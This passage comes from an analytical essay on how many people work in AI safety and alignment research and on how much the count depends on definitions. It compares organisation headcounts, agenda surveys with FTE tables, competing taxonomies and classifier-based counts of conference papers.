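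Correcting individual rows would not change the total much. Raising the Berkeley group to 18 and Google DeepMind to 40 adds 18 people to 604. The Berkeley researcher's more serious objection was that McAleese had counted the people who work at AI safety organisations and called that the size of the field. Many academics work on technical safety without belonging to a group that uses the name "AI safety". Some employees of safety organisations do other work, so the count also includes people it shouldn't, but the researcher expected the missing people to outnumber them.

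McAleese agreed that he was using one number as a proxy for the other. He gave the example of someone who works on language models, splits the week between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods, and is not on his list. The researcher replied that the list also leaves out people who work on safety more or less full time but don't describe themselves that way. McAleese said he might add an "other" category. Counts of papers can include some of these people, because they cover authors from outside safety organisations.

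The same critic found Chinese groups notably absent, including some with "AI safety" in their names. The technical table has only one identifiably Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. American university programmes labelled "responsible AI" are also missing. Whether they belong depends on what AI safety means, and the critic wanted McAleese to publish his guidelines. Another commenter thought that dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing. McAleese said he had never come across the ones they named and would work on including them.

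The figure of 604 is probably too low as a count of everyone doing technical safety research. It may still be too high as a count of alignment researchers, because it includes some people who don't work on alignment, and adding the people it misses would not correct that.

### Growth since 2017

Older estimates were much smaller. In a 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin put the number of people working on how to make AI safe at fewer than 100. McAleese's 2022 count was about 300 technical FTEs and 100 others. In January 2023, 80,000 Hours published an estimate of 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000, and about three quarters of the 400 did technical research, according to *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*. The organisation also estimated, with high uncertainty, that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles. Including them brings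 the 2023 total to about 1,200, slightly more than McAleese's total for 2025.

The totals of 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 604 in 2025 come from lists that cover different groups of people. The rows of the 2022 list add up to 277, including 80 independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. McAleese found most of these 80 by going through the authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. The 2025 list has no row for these groups. Excluding them from the 2022 list leaves 197 people at named organisations, and on that basis the number tripled by 2025 rather than doubling.

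Tripling overstates the growth, however, because McAleese also searched more thoroughly the second time. Roughly 140 of the 604 belong to groups that the 2025 table dates to 2022 or earlier but that have no row of their own in the 2022 list. Some of their members were probably counted among the earlier 80. The field clearly grew quickly over those three years, but the two lists cannot give a precise rate.

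McAleese also fitted curves to estimates for each year since 2010 and found that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year and technical organisations by 24%. The FTE curve uses each organisation's 2025 staff numbers for every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010 and Anthropic has 40 in 2021. A commenter who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI, while the model's estimate for that year is about 50. McAleese agreed that the estimate was too high. Overestimating early headcounts makes growth look slower, so actual growth was probably faster than 21% a year.

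Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen between the two versions. His estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 was under 50 in the 2022 version and over 100 in the 2025 version. The commenter suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had worked on safety for years, and calculated that he might be missing enough current researchers to raise the total by 50 to 100%, from 604 to about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese answered that he had added organisations, but that part of the difference came from a change of model, since in the old one he had assumed that each organisation grew steadily from a single person. The upward revision is therefore weaker evidence of an undercount than it looks, though it is consistent with what the academics told him.

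No comparable list for 2026 seems to have appeared. 80,000 Hours estimates a few thousand people but gives no breakdown. *Loss of control*, its current profile of that risk, adds only that not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. Readers therefore can't tell how many do technical research, or how many of those would remain if interpretability and evaluations were excluded. 80,000 Hours also largely avoids the word "aligned" in the profile because people disagree so much about its meaning, and lists half a dozen definitions in a footnote. For these reasons, its figure should not be used as a count of alignment researchers.

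Training programmes make the present total harder to estimate. One person who works on building up the field expected technical safety fellowships to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. Most fellowships last months, so the number of FTEs would be far smaller, but including fellows in training could still add hundreds to a count. McAleese's entry for MATS is 20.

### The narrow count

*PSA*, published by Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett in June 2026, gives no total but lists everyone they knew of who was working on how to align superintelligent AI. The list is short: the Alignment Research Center, which is pursuing a research idea of Paul Christiano's; parts of Google DeepMind; "probably" Sequent, a new organisation announced the day before; scattered people at universities or working independently, some of them around Berkeley; and, as the last item, two question marks.

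Nguyen and Barnett regarded most of what the safety community does as indirect and left it out, including capability evaluations, risk assessments, control, policy, AI science and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. They also left out work on making current models behave well, although they accepted that some of it, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, might help with the harder problem. Many people who align today's models hope those models will help align the next ones, and so on up to superintelligence. Nguyen and Barnett acknowledged this plan but did not count it as direct work.

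Nguyen and Barnett, who do not work on alignment themselves, said they were not necessarily calling anyone's choice of work a mistake. They soon decided that the post's original, broader title was unnecessarily provocative. The present title limits the claim to people working *directly* on *superintelligent* alignment. In a note added at the top, they explained that much of the other safety work, and perhaps all of it, also aims at a future in which superintelligent systems are aligned. They claimed only that not much work "unarguably directly" tries to solve that problem.

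McAleese's table gives a rough idea of the numbers, with 4 FTEs for the Alignment Research Center and 8 for agent foundations groups. Nguyen and Barnett named none of those groups, though they may have meant "scattered people" to cover some of them. The table has no separate row for the parts of Google DeepMind they had in mind. A total of one or two dozen, before adding Sequent, would fit both sources.

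Several people replied suggesting additions to the list. One asked why MIRI was missing, quoting a statement by Rob Bensinger of MIRI that it still had a very small alignment research team. McAleese had treated MIRI's technical research as closed since 2024 and listed 5 of its people under advocacy, so the team is missing from both counts. Others suggested Softmax, Geodesic and Truthful AI (Owain Evans's group), which together have 10 FTEs in McAleese's table. Adding every small group proposed would still leave the narrow count in the tens.

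Counting people who work on current models changes the headcount far more. The commenter who put direct alignment work at a few hundred people said that investment has gone mostly into incremental improvements, partly because many researchers now hope to align systems slightly more capable than people and then go on "building the plane as we fly it." The commenter thought it a stretch to say that such work is not alignment merely because it might not scale forever. Research on detecting misalignment has also increased greatly. The commenter would accept a distinction between detecting misalignment and making systems more aligned, but found it needlessly confrontational to tell people who work on detection that they do not work on alignment. If asked for the best way to work on alignment, the commenter might suggest "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned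 to study them.

This estimate agrees reasonably well with McAleese's rows. Interpretability, language-model safety, reinforcement-learning safety, agent foundations and theory total 245 FTEs, or 435 with the whole miscellaneous category. The commenter could therefore be counting the same few hundred people as Nguyen and Barnett and disagreeing with them only about whether to call that work direct.

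The commenter considered the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work some of the most promising on the conceptual difficulties, and thought that machine-learning researchers and policymakers underrate foundational work. They also saw a real chance that incremental methods would fail during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. But they objected to the conclusion that incremental progress does not help.

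### What "aligning superintelligence" includes

One of the better replies pointed out that Nguyen and Barnett could mean either methods that would work for an AI of any ability, or methods that work for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors if they had enough time. The second task could be much easier, and it might be sufficient.

The difference matters for debate, which Nguyen and Barnett count in part. Another commenter argued that debate clearly does not scale indefinitely, and that it only produces rewards for training, which are not enough to align a system without further assumptions or another technique. So the list should exclude debate under the first meaning, and under the second it is hard to see why it should exclude other practical research on current models. The criticism is fair, because the list seems to follow Nguyen and Barnett's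 sense of which projects are aimed at superintelligence more than any consistent test of the methods.

The post also switched between two goals, making AI share human values and making it follow human instructions. According to one commenter, the Alignment Research Center does not need AI to share human values. It wants models that keep to their specification, and would be satisfied with a model that secretly wanted to make paperclips but never acted on it. A definition that required good values could therefore exclude the one organisation that nearly everybody puts on the narrow list.

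Another commenter proposed calling most current research "meta-alignment". Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, expects its techniques to be useful for alignment but has no concrete plan for solving it. The commenter would put much of the work at Redwood Research, Truthful AI and Anthropic in the same group. On this view, the field has quietly moved from alignment to meta-alignment without abandoning the problem. The term allows separate counts of alignment and meta-alignment researchers. However, the distinction depends on whether researchers have a plan for the whole problem, and a person can make a necessary contribution without one.

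Some of the disagreement was about whether theory has to come first. One commenter thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because developers had built highly capable AI without understanding intelligence, mostly by adding data and computing power and seeing what worked. The commenter expected alignment to develop the same way, through narrow questions such as whether people can tell from a model's written reasoning that it is going wrong. Someone pointed out in reply that the Alignment Research Center also intends to apply its methods to language models, so theory is more closely connected to current AI than the comment suggests.

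Others asked how anyone could use trial and error on a general intelligence that was already out of control. One objected that experiments on aligning a superintelligence require building the thing that kills everyone. Commenters then cited general relativity as a case of theory coming first and early nuclear reactors as a case of learning by building. The reactor example is mixed, because physicists knew in advance that a chain reaction would grow once each generation of neutrons produced a larger one, but they had to measure materials to find out when that would happen. People who think alignment resembles the reactor case have reason to count both theorists and experimenters.

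### Sequent

In the same month, researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus founded Sequent, a nonprofit that aims to find methods giving people higher confidence in the safety of superintelligent AI (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Its founders said that alignment was "not on track". Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads the organisation. Two weeks after the launch, the founders discovered that another company was already called Sequent, and they changed their organisation's name to Resolution (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

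Resolution named seven founding members and aims to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years. At that size, it would be three to seven times as large as the agent foundations and theory groups in McAleese's table combined. Its founders say that no large organisation in AI alignment had focused on theory before.

Much of this growth in the narrow count will come from people who already worked in the field. McAleese's table listed Timaeus's researchers under interpretability and the institute's alignment team under evaluations. If a future count puts Resolution under theory, as seems natural, the number of theorists will rise and the other two categories will shrink, even where people continue the same research. The founders also expect to recruit experienced researchers, who are scarce, and acknowledge that they may be competing with other new organisations for them. They do not currently plan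 to hire researchers who need substantial mentoring. Hiring 60 people in this way could add far fewer than 60 to the field.

Nguyen and Barnett were right to write "probably" beside Resolution's name, because its programme includes research they elsewhere call indirect. One of its two routes to higher confidence is a better scientific understanding of deep learning. The founders argue that a very complete theory of how networks learn would make certain alignment problems trivial, since researchers could rule out some outcomes from the training data and training process alone. They do not expect to get that far, but think partial understanding could improve how developers train models in the near term.

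The other route is to prove asymptotic guarantees, which show that a way of training AI, such as debate, brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove these guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

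The founders think the two kinds of research need each other. Singular learning theory might show developers when to intervene during training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight could specify that behaviour if researchers also had an account of what models are likely to learn. If the founders are right, a definition of alignment research that includes debate but excludes the science of training would split a single project.

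Resolution has kept growing since the launch. It has a grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that part of the money depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Resolution has also taken on a group that works on agent foundations, which belongs in the narrow count under almost any definition. The group's announcement, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, predicts that this research, like most AI safety work, will be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race towards it.

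The group joined partly to try using AI to speed up its research, which is also a large part of Resolution's plan. The founders want AI systems to do mathematics and run experiments under the direction of experienced researchers. They expect most of the organisation's impact to come from success at this, though they are not confident that it will work in time. An FTE count leaves out work done by AI, so two theory groups with ten people each would look the same in McAleese's table even if one also had a thousand AI agents checking proofs.

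## Surveys of research agendas

McAleese's table assigns each organisation to one category, so it doesn't show how a large company's researchers divide their time. Surveys of research agendas group the work by agenda and then estimate how many people do it. The most detailed is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series. It sorts about 800 links to papers and posts into some 70 agendas and gives FTE estimates for most of them.

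### How Arb Research made the review

The reviewers call their work shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. They also used only public information, so they missed anything AI companies keep private.

The reviewers began with about 3,300 links, nearly all from the year ending 30 November 2025. The links came from preprints that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" (a competing term among academics), from the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, another site where alignment researchers post. A language model made a first selection, which the reviewers then went through by hand. They also asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

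A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment agenda, found that the review's entry on the company gave three real papers invented titles and cited a critique that did not exist. The entry now has the right titles. The reviewers do not explain how they estimated FTEs, so those figures deserve more caution than the lists of papers.

Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work intended to stop future AI systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". This includes making models follow instructions, giving them good values, controlling them, and finding out how dangerous they are. The definition depends on the researcher's goal, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's does, but it applies only to future systems. Arb excludes misuse, policy, strategy, security and general capability evaluations, along with most work on restraining AI capabilities.

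Some entries cover work that these exclusions rule out. One agenda covers tests of whether models can help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which is a misuse risk. Another, "capability evals", includes a study of whether AI tools make experienced programmers more productive. Safeguards, meaning filters and monitors that run while a model is in use, are probably the largest mismatch, since one of their main purposes is to prevent misuse.

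The definition of an agenda is also loose. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, the papers in an agenda may share methods, aims, or simply a set of leaders and collaborators. This definition covers both Anthropic's work on circuits, which is a coherent programme, and the ordinary training of chatbots, which the reviewers describe as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious".

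### How the categories changed from 2023 to 2025

The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. This is poor evidence of growth because the reviewers say they also looked harder. A critic of the series argued that the 2024 edition should not be published because its length would fool people into thinking there had been a lot of progress. The reviewers disagreed, but warned readers that activity is not the same as progress.

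Every edition classified the disputed areas differently. In 2023, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* put evaluations, interpretability and the science of deep learning together under "Understand existing models". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* kept that heading but gave each area its own group. It described evaluations as "arguably not itself safety work but a useful input". The group for deep-learning science had two entries, Timaeus and a set of researchers including Andrew Saxe, only part of whose work concerned safety.

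In 2025, the reviewers made evaluations one of the review's main divisions because there were so many of them. *Evals* (2025), a page on the review's website, divides them into 12 agendas with 183 listed papers, a few of which appear twice. Nobody seems to have answered the doubt raised a year earlier about whether evaluations are safety work. The reviewers also dropped the separate group for deep-learning science and put the closest agenda, on learning dynamics, under interpretability.

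The reviewers also changed the main division of the list, which in 2024 had separated work on understanding models from work on controlling them. The new list separates "black-box" research, which deals with a model's behaviour, from "white-box" research, which looks inside it. They named fewer agendas after particular people and groups, added sections on training data and on systems of several AIs, and stopped collecting funding figures.

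The 2024 edition has no category called "alignment", partly because, according to a footnote, much interpretability research aims at interventions for alignment or control. Readers who want to count alignment researchers have to decide for themselves which agendas to include.

### Estimates for the main agendas

The table gives the 2025 estimates for the largest agendas and for some smaller ones in the disputed areas and theory.

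| Agenda | What researchers do | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Train models to give better answers | Over 500 |
| Safeguards | Filter and monitor models in use | 100+ |
| Capability evaluations | Test what models can do | 100+ |
| Red-teaming | Provoke bad behaviour | 100+ |
| Reverse engineering | Work out a network's algorithms | 100–200 |
| Synthetic data | Use AI-written data to align models | 50–150 |
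| Sparse coding | Split internal activity into readable features | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts | Detect ideas such as deception inside a model | 50–100 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read a model's written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Deception evaluations | Test whether models deceive people | 30–80 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple internal tools to safety problems | 30–60 |
| Autonomy evaluations | Test how well models do long tasks alone | 10–50 |
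| Learning dynamics | Study how structure forms during training | 10–50 |
| Control | Get safe work from models that may be hostile | 5–50 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method works in the limit | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formalise explanations of network behaviour | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents | 3 |

The 14 interpretability agendas, including learning dynamics, have an estimated total of 384 to 934 FTEs. The 12 evaluation agendas total at least 361 FTEs, and eight theory agendas, excluding agent foundations, total 14 to 73.

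These sums overstate the number of people. McAleese counts 122 FTEs in interpretability, less than a third of Arb Research's minimum. The difference comes partly from academics whom McAleese missed and partly from double counting, since the reviewers let people and papers appear under several agendas. *Subliminal Learning*, a paper by Cloud and colleagues on how models pass on traits through hidden signals in data, appears under emergent misalignment, model psychopathology and tests for hidden messages. Pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" have the same ten names, including Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers, and the same estimate of 30 to 60.

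The ranges are also hard to compare over time. The 2024 edition listed 9 FTEs for control and named a handful of people, mostly at Redwood Research. The 2025 edition gives a range of 5–50 and also names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute. Red-teaming rose from 10–50 to over 100, while the agenda of using weak models to supervise stronger ones fell from 10–50 to 2–20. Some of these changes probably reflect hiring or people moving to other work, but redrawing the boundaries between agendas could have a similar effect.

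### Whether ordinary post-training counts

The largest agenda, iterative alignment, is mostly what AI companies call post-training. After a model has learned to predict text, the companies train it further so that it follows instructions and gives answers people like. Arb Research puts the number of people doing this at over 500 "in some sense". By comparison, McAleese's total for all of technical AI safety is 604.

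If none of the 500 were already in McAleese's table, adding them would raise the total to more than 1,100 and the share of the field employed at AI companies from 15% to more than half.

The estimate is very uncertain. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gave more than 1,000 FTEs for the same agenda, which its reviewers labelled a "non-agenda". AI companies expanded over the following year, so the lower figure more likely reflects a different guess than a real decline. Using the older estimate would bring McAleese's total to over 1,600.

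The case for including post-training is that it fits the usual definition of alignment. The reviewers also list instruction-following as part of AI safety.

One argument against including post-training is that Arb Research defines safety by what the work is intended to prevent, and many people on post-training teams may just be trying to make a better product. The reviewers had to supply a theory of how the work would reduce risk. That theory assumes, among other things, that alignment is easier than the dangerous capabilities, that models will not be able to deceive people without practice, and that training for good behaviour also removes bad behaviour. Someone who rejects these assumptions could leave post-training out of a count concerned with superintelligence.

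Whether to count chatbot training (iterative alignment) as alignment can matter as much as whether to count disputed areas such as interpretability and evaluations. The low ends of the review's 63 other estimates add up to 1,142 FTEs. Removing interpretability and evaluations leaves 397, and adding iterative alignment brings the total to at least 897. Double counting makes all three figures too high but is unlikely to change the pattern.

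Counts of staff at individual companies also depend on the definition of alignment. Arb Research puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. A company could report a much higher share by including the people who train its models to be helpful.

### Sorting the agendas on Ngo's grid

The reviewers tagged many agendas with an approach and a "target case", which they adapted from the two axes of Ngo's grid. With these tags, one can estimate how many people work in the corner that Ngo calls alignment research.

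The approaches follow Ngo's three rows: engineering, the study of behaviour, and the study of what happens inside a model. The reviewers added a fourth, mathematics and philosophy, for work that supplies concepts to the others. This work belongs in the bottom row, with agent foundations.

The table sorts 39 agendas that have both tags and an FTE estimate. Of these, 28 each fit in only one cell, and the figures are the sums of the low ends and of the high ends of their estimates.

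| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 215 or more | None | None |
| Behavioural | 230 or more | 30–150 | 40–90 |
| Cognitive or mathematical | None | 42–100 | 144–355 |

The other 11 agendas have mixed tags that spread them over several cells, and together they have 205 to 645 FTEs. Sparse coding, for example, is tagged as both engineering and cognitive. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry on the review's website, has an approach but no target case, so its 30 to 60 FTEs do not fit in the table. The sort does not cover the review's other agendas, which could add people to any cell.

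The alignment corner, at the bottom right, has 144 to 355 FTEs. Almost all of them work on interpretability or learning dynamics:

| Agenda in the corner | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100 | 200 |
| Extracting a model's hidden knowledge | 20 | 40 |
| Learning dynamics | 10 | 50 |
| Causal abstractions | 10 | 30 |
| Tiling agents | 1 | 10 |
| Heuristic explanations | 1 | 10 |
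| Behaviour alignment theory | 1 | 10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 144 | 355 |

Research on causal abstractions tests whether a network carries out a simpler algorithm that people can understand. Research on tiling agents concerns how an AI could modify itself without losing its goals. Behaviour alignment theory uses formal models to predict, for example, when an AI would seek power or resist shutdown.

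Without the first four agendas, the corner has 4–35 FTEs. Adding asymptotic guarantees, the learning-theoretic agenda and two other small theory agendas would raise the range to 14–68 FTEs. McAleese's 8 people in agent foundations would raise it a little further. These figures are close to Nguyen and Barnett's narrow count, which did not rely on Ngo's grid.

The result depends heavily on the tags. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put reverse engineering, causal abstractions and learning dynamics in the pessimistic column, where Ngo also put mechanistic interpretability. Moving them back would reduce the corner from 144–355 to 24–75 with no change in staffing.

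An estimate with a wider boundary is less sensitive to these judgments. Counting the corner and the cells directly above it and to its left gives 226 to 545 FTEs, whichever edition's tags one uses for those three agendas, because they only move between neighbouring cells. Guaranteed-safe AI, which aims to prove that an AI's outputs meet a formal specification, would add 10 to 100 FTEs. Its tags combine engineering and cognitive research for the worst case.

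The opposite corner, which Ngo associates with capabilities research, has at least 215 FTEs even without iterative alignment. Arb Research places safeguards, chain-of-thought monitoring, synthetic data, data filtering and several other agendas there. The 2024 edition also put iterative alignment there, and including its 500 people raises the figure to at least 715. Read literally, the grid places a large share of the people in a review of safety research closer to capabilities research. Many of them would reasonably object, since a filter that blocks requests for help with a bioweapon doesn't make the model more capable.

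One reason for this odd result is that the reviewers changed the meaning of Ngo's columns. Ngo separates research on a model's average behaviour from research on its worst behaviour, whereas the reviewers sort research by how difficult alignment would have to be for it to matter. Their worst case is a world in which AI systems commonly seek power and can deceive people from the start. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer is useful in such a world, so they put it in the worst-case column, even though it measures only the model's ability. A safeguard against very rare attacks may still go in the average column because it assumes a fairly cooperative model.

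The low and high ends of the sums are unlikely to be right, because either would require the reviewers to have erred in the same direction on every agenda. Double counting also affects the sums. They are best used to compare definitions of alignment, since the same estimates can yield a few dozen alignment researchers or several hundred, depending on the definition.

### Two other taxonomies

Other surveys divide the same research differently. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to help funders avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. The survey covers "safe AI development", which they describe as broader than alignment because it also includes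 large-scale misuse.

They placed each paper in the one category that fitted it best:

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |

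Two more categories, multi-agent safety and control, had no papers. This is no longer true of control, for which the 2025 review lists 22 papers and posts and names teams at all three companies.

Removing interpretability and evaluations leaves 52 of the 80 papers, and removing human feedback as well leaves 21. Whether training methods are included again makes a larger difference than whether either disputed area is. But the human feedback category contains debate as well as RLHF, so anyone excluding commercial post-training would need to check the individual papers to avoid losing research on supervising superhuman systems.

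Because companies may not publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered how reputation, regulation and the chance of making products more useful might encourage each kind of research.

*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives no counts but arranges the field under eight headings, one of which is "Alignment". That heading covers teaching values to models, scalable oversight, how strong optimisation goes wrong, and alignment among several agents. Interpretability and evaluation have separate headings, so in this taxonomy both are part of technical safety but outside alignment.

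The three schemes place several kinds of work differently:

| Research | Arb Research | Delaney and colleagues | *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | White-box safety | Own category | Interpretability |
| Learning dynamics | White-box safety | No category | No heading |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Evaluations | Safety evaluations | Evaluation and deployment |
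| RLHF | Iterative alignment | Human feedback | Alignment |
| Debate | Using AI to solve alignment | Human feedback | Alignment |
| Unlearning | Black-box safety | Own category | Interpretability |
| Agent foundations | Theory | No category | Formal methods |

Each survey classifies unlearning differently. Suppose a paper describes training a model to forget how to grow a dangerous virus. Delaney and colleagues would put it under unlearning. The postdoc groups unlearning with model editing, which changes particular pieces of a model's knowledge, and puts both under interpretability. Arb Research lists unlearning as black-box safety, although the reviewers say the agenda mixes black-box and white-box methods.

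The difference affects any narrower count made by subtracting interpretability. Subtracting it would remove the virus paper under the postdoc's scheme but not under the other two. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 FTEs work on unlearning, the same range it gives for learning dynamics.

Deep-learning science is the hardest area to compare because two of the schemes have no category for it. A paper on how a model's internal structure develops might go under interpretability, and one on why models generalise badly might go under robustness. Someone using either scheme could include or exclude individual papers, but would have to re-sort them to report a total for the area.

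A member of the team behind the 2024 review of company papers suggested comparing its taxonomy with the postdoc's. The postdoc replied that the earlier one focused on AI companies, while the new one leaned towards academia because of the postdoc's own background. This may explain why the postdoc's taxonomy has separate headings for formal methods and robustness, which have long academic histories, and why nearly two-fifths of the company papers concern human feedback.

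The postdoc's "Alignment" heading also nearly reverses Ngo's result. It includes RLHF, which Ngo places close to capabilities research, and leaves out agent foundations, Ngo's clearest example of alignment. By Arb Research's estimates, the heading would cover more than 500 FTEs, mostly in post-training, but almost none of the people whose work Ngo most clearly considers alignment.

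## Counts of published papers

Counts of papers include academics whom McAleese's list of organisations missed. There are too many papers to read, so the people counting them write a definition of safety research and use software to apply it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research trends, applied a broad definition to AI research in general. A 2026 count used a narrower definition for papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences.

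| | ETO | Conference count |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Making AI systems work as intended in real use, with few harmful side effects | Research on advanced AI and misalignment, kept separate from reliability, explainable AI and fairness |
| Method | Classifier trained with the help of staff labels | Language model that reads each title and abstract |
| Papers covered | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | 55,794 accepted papers, 2019–2026 |
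| Safety papers | About 45,000 | 2,328 |
| Share of papers covered | About 2% | 4.2% |

### ETO's broad definition

ETO counts research as AI safety if it focuses on preventing systems that do well in the laboratory from failing in real use, as can happen when their data change or somebody feeds them malicious inputs. This ordinarily includes explainability, robustness, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and the testing and monitoring of systems in use. It can even include training for the people who operate them. A paper on helping a self-driving car recognise stop signs in snow would count, and so would one on racial bias in credit scoring.

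To build the classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as relevant to safety or not. They then wrote 83 rough sorting rules, most of them based on keywords or publication dates, and trained a statistical model on the labels these rules produced. ETO uses the model's results only for articles that its other software has already classified as AI research.

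ETO's *Documentation* for its collection of articles reports how well the model did on articles that people had labelled. About 73% of the articles the model marked as safety research were correctly marked, and it found about 80% of the safety articles. If these rates held everywhere, the 45,000 would include about 12,000 articles that don't belong and leave out about 8,000 that do, so the corrected total would be about 41,000. But ETO had chosen many of the test articles because they might concern safety. Such articles are much rarer in the AI literature as a whole, so a larger share of the 45,000 could be mistakes.

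People had trouble applying the definition too. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first label 75% of the time.

The figure of 45,000 comes from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. ETO has since updated its website to cover 2019 to 2024. The new page gives no total, but it lists 11,829 articles with American authors and puts their share at 21%, which implies a total of about 56,000. The difference between the two totals is a poor measure of growth, because ETO has probably changed how it processes articles or their authors' affiliations. In the earlier data, about 13,500 articles (30%) had American authors, so the American count fell by more than 1,000 even though American output was rising.

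The update also shows how broad the definition is. It lists Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, among the ten companies with the most safety articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. ETO's *Documentation* for the website states that the figures cover only articles with an English title or abstract, so much Chinese research is missing.

### What the broad definition leaves out

This broad definition still leaves out some work that a narrower one would include. ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas, studies of the safety field itself, most research on privacy, and theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. Papers are also less likely to qualify if their main contribution is to reframe a problem or raise questions for later research. ETO's rule is to leave out articles whose relevance is unclear.

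These exclusions could remove some of the field's central texts. Someone who followed ETO's guidance strictly could exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* because it is a research agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* credits that paper with turning philosophical worries about superintelligence into a technical agenda of five problems, including scalable oversight.

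ETO's count is especially likely to omit papers by theorists who work on superintelligence. For example, a paper that proposes a new definition of what it would mean for an AI to accept correction mainly reframes a problem, and it may not concern any system that people could use today. ETO lists alignment with human intentions as a safety topic, so its count of 45,000 articles will include some of this research, but it may still omit some work by the one or two dozen people in Nguyen and Barnett's narrow count. Much of this group's work also appears as posts on the Alignment Forum, which an index of scholarly articles would not normally cover. Subtracting topics from ETO's total is therefore not enough to produce a narrow count.

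### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

The 2026 conference count uses a definition much closer to what people in the safety community mean by the term. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of every accepted paper and assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, general capabilities, or a class for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI. Papers on snow-covered stop signs and biased credit scores would normally fall outside the safety class.

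| Year | Share about safety | Papers about safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The figures for 2026 do not include NeurIPS.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI research treats racism, uses nearly the same four classes. It covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the same three and three others devoted to ethics and society. It found 2,182 safety papers, or 3.1%. The two counts overlap heavily but come from separate classifications, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the results depend on the details.

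| Subject | Conference count | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
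| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | No category | 91 |
| Auditing | No category | 13 |
| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

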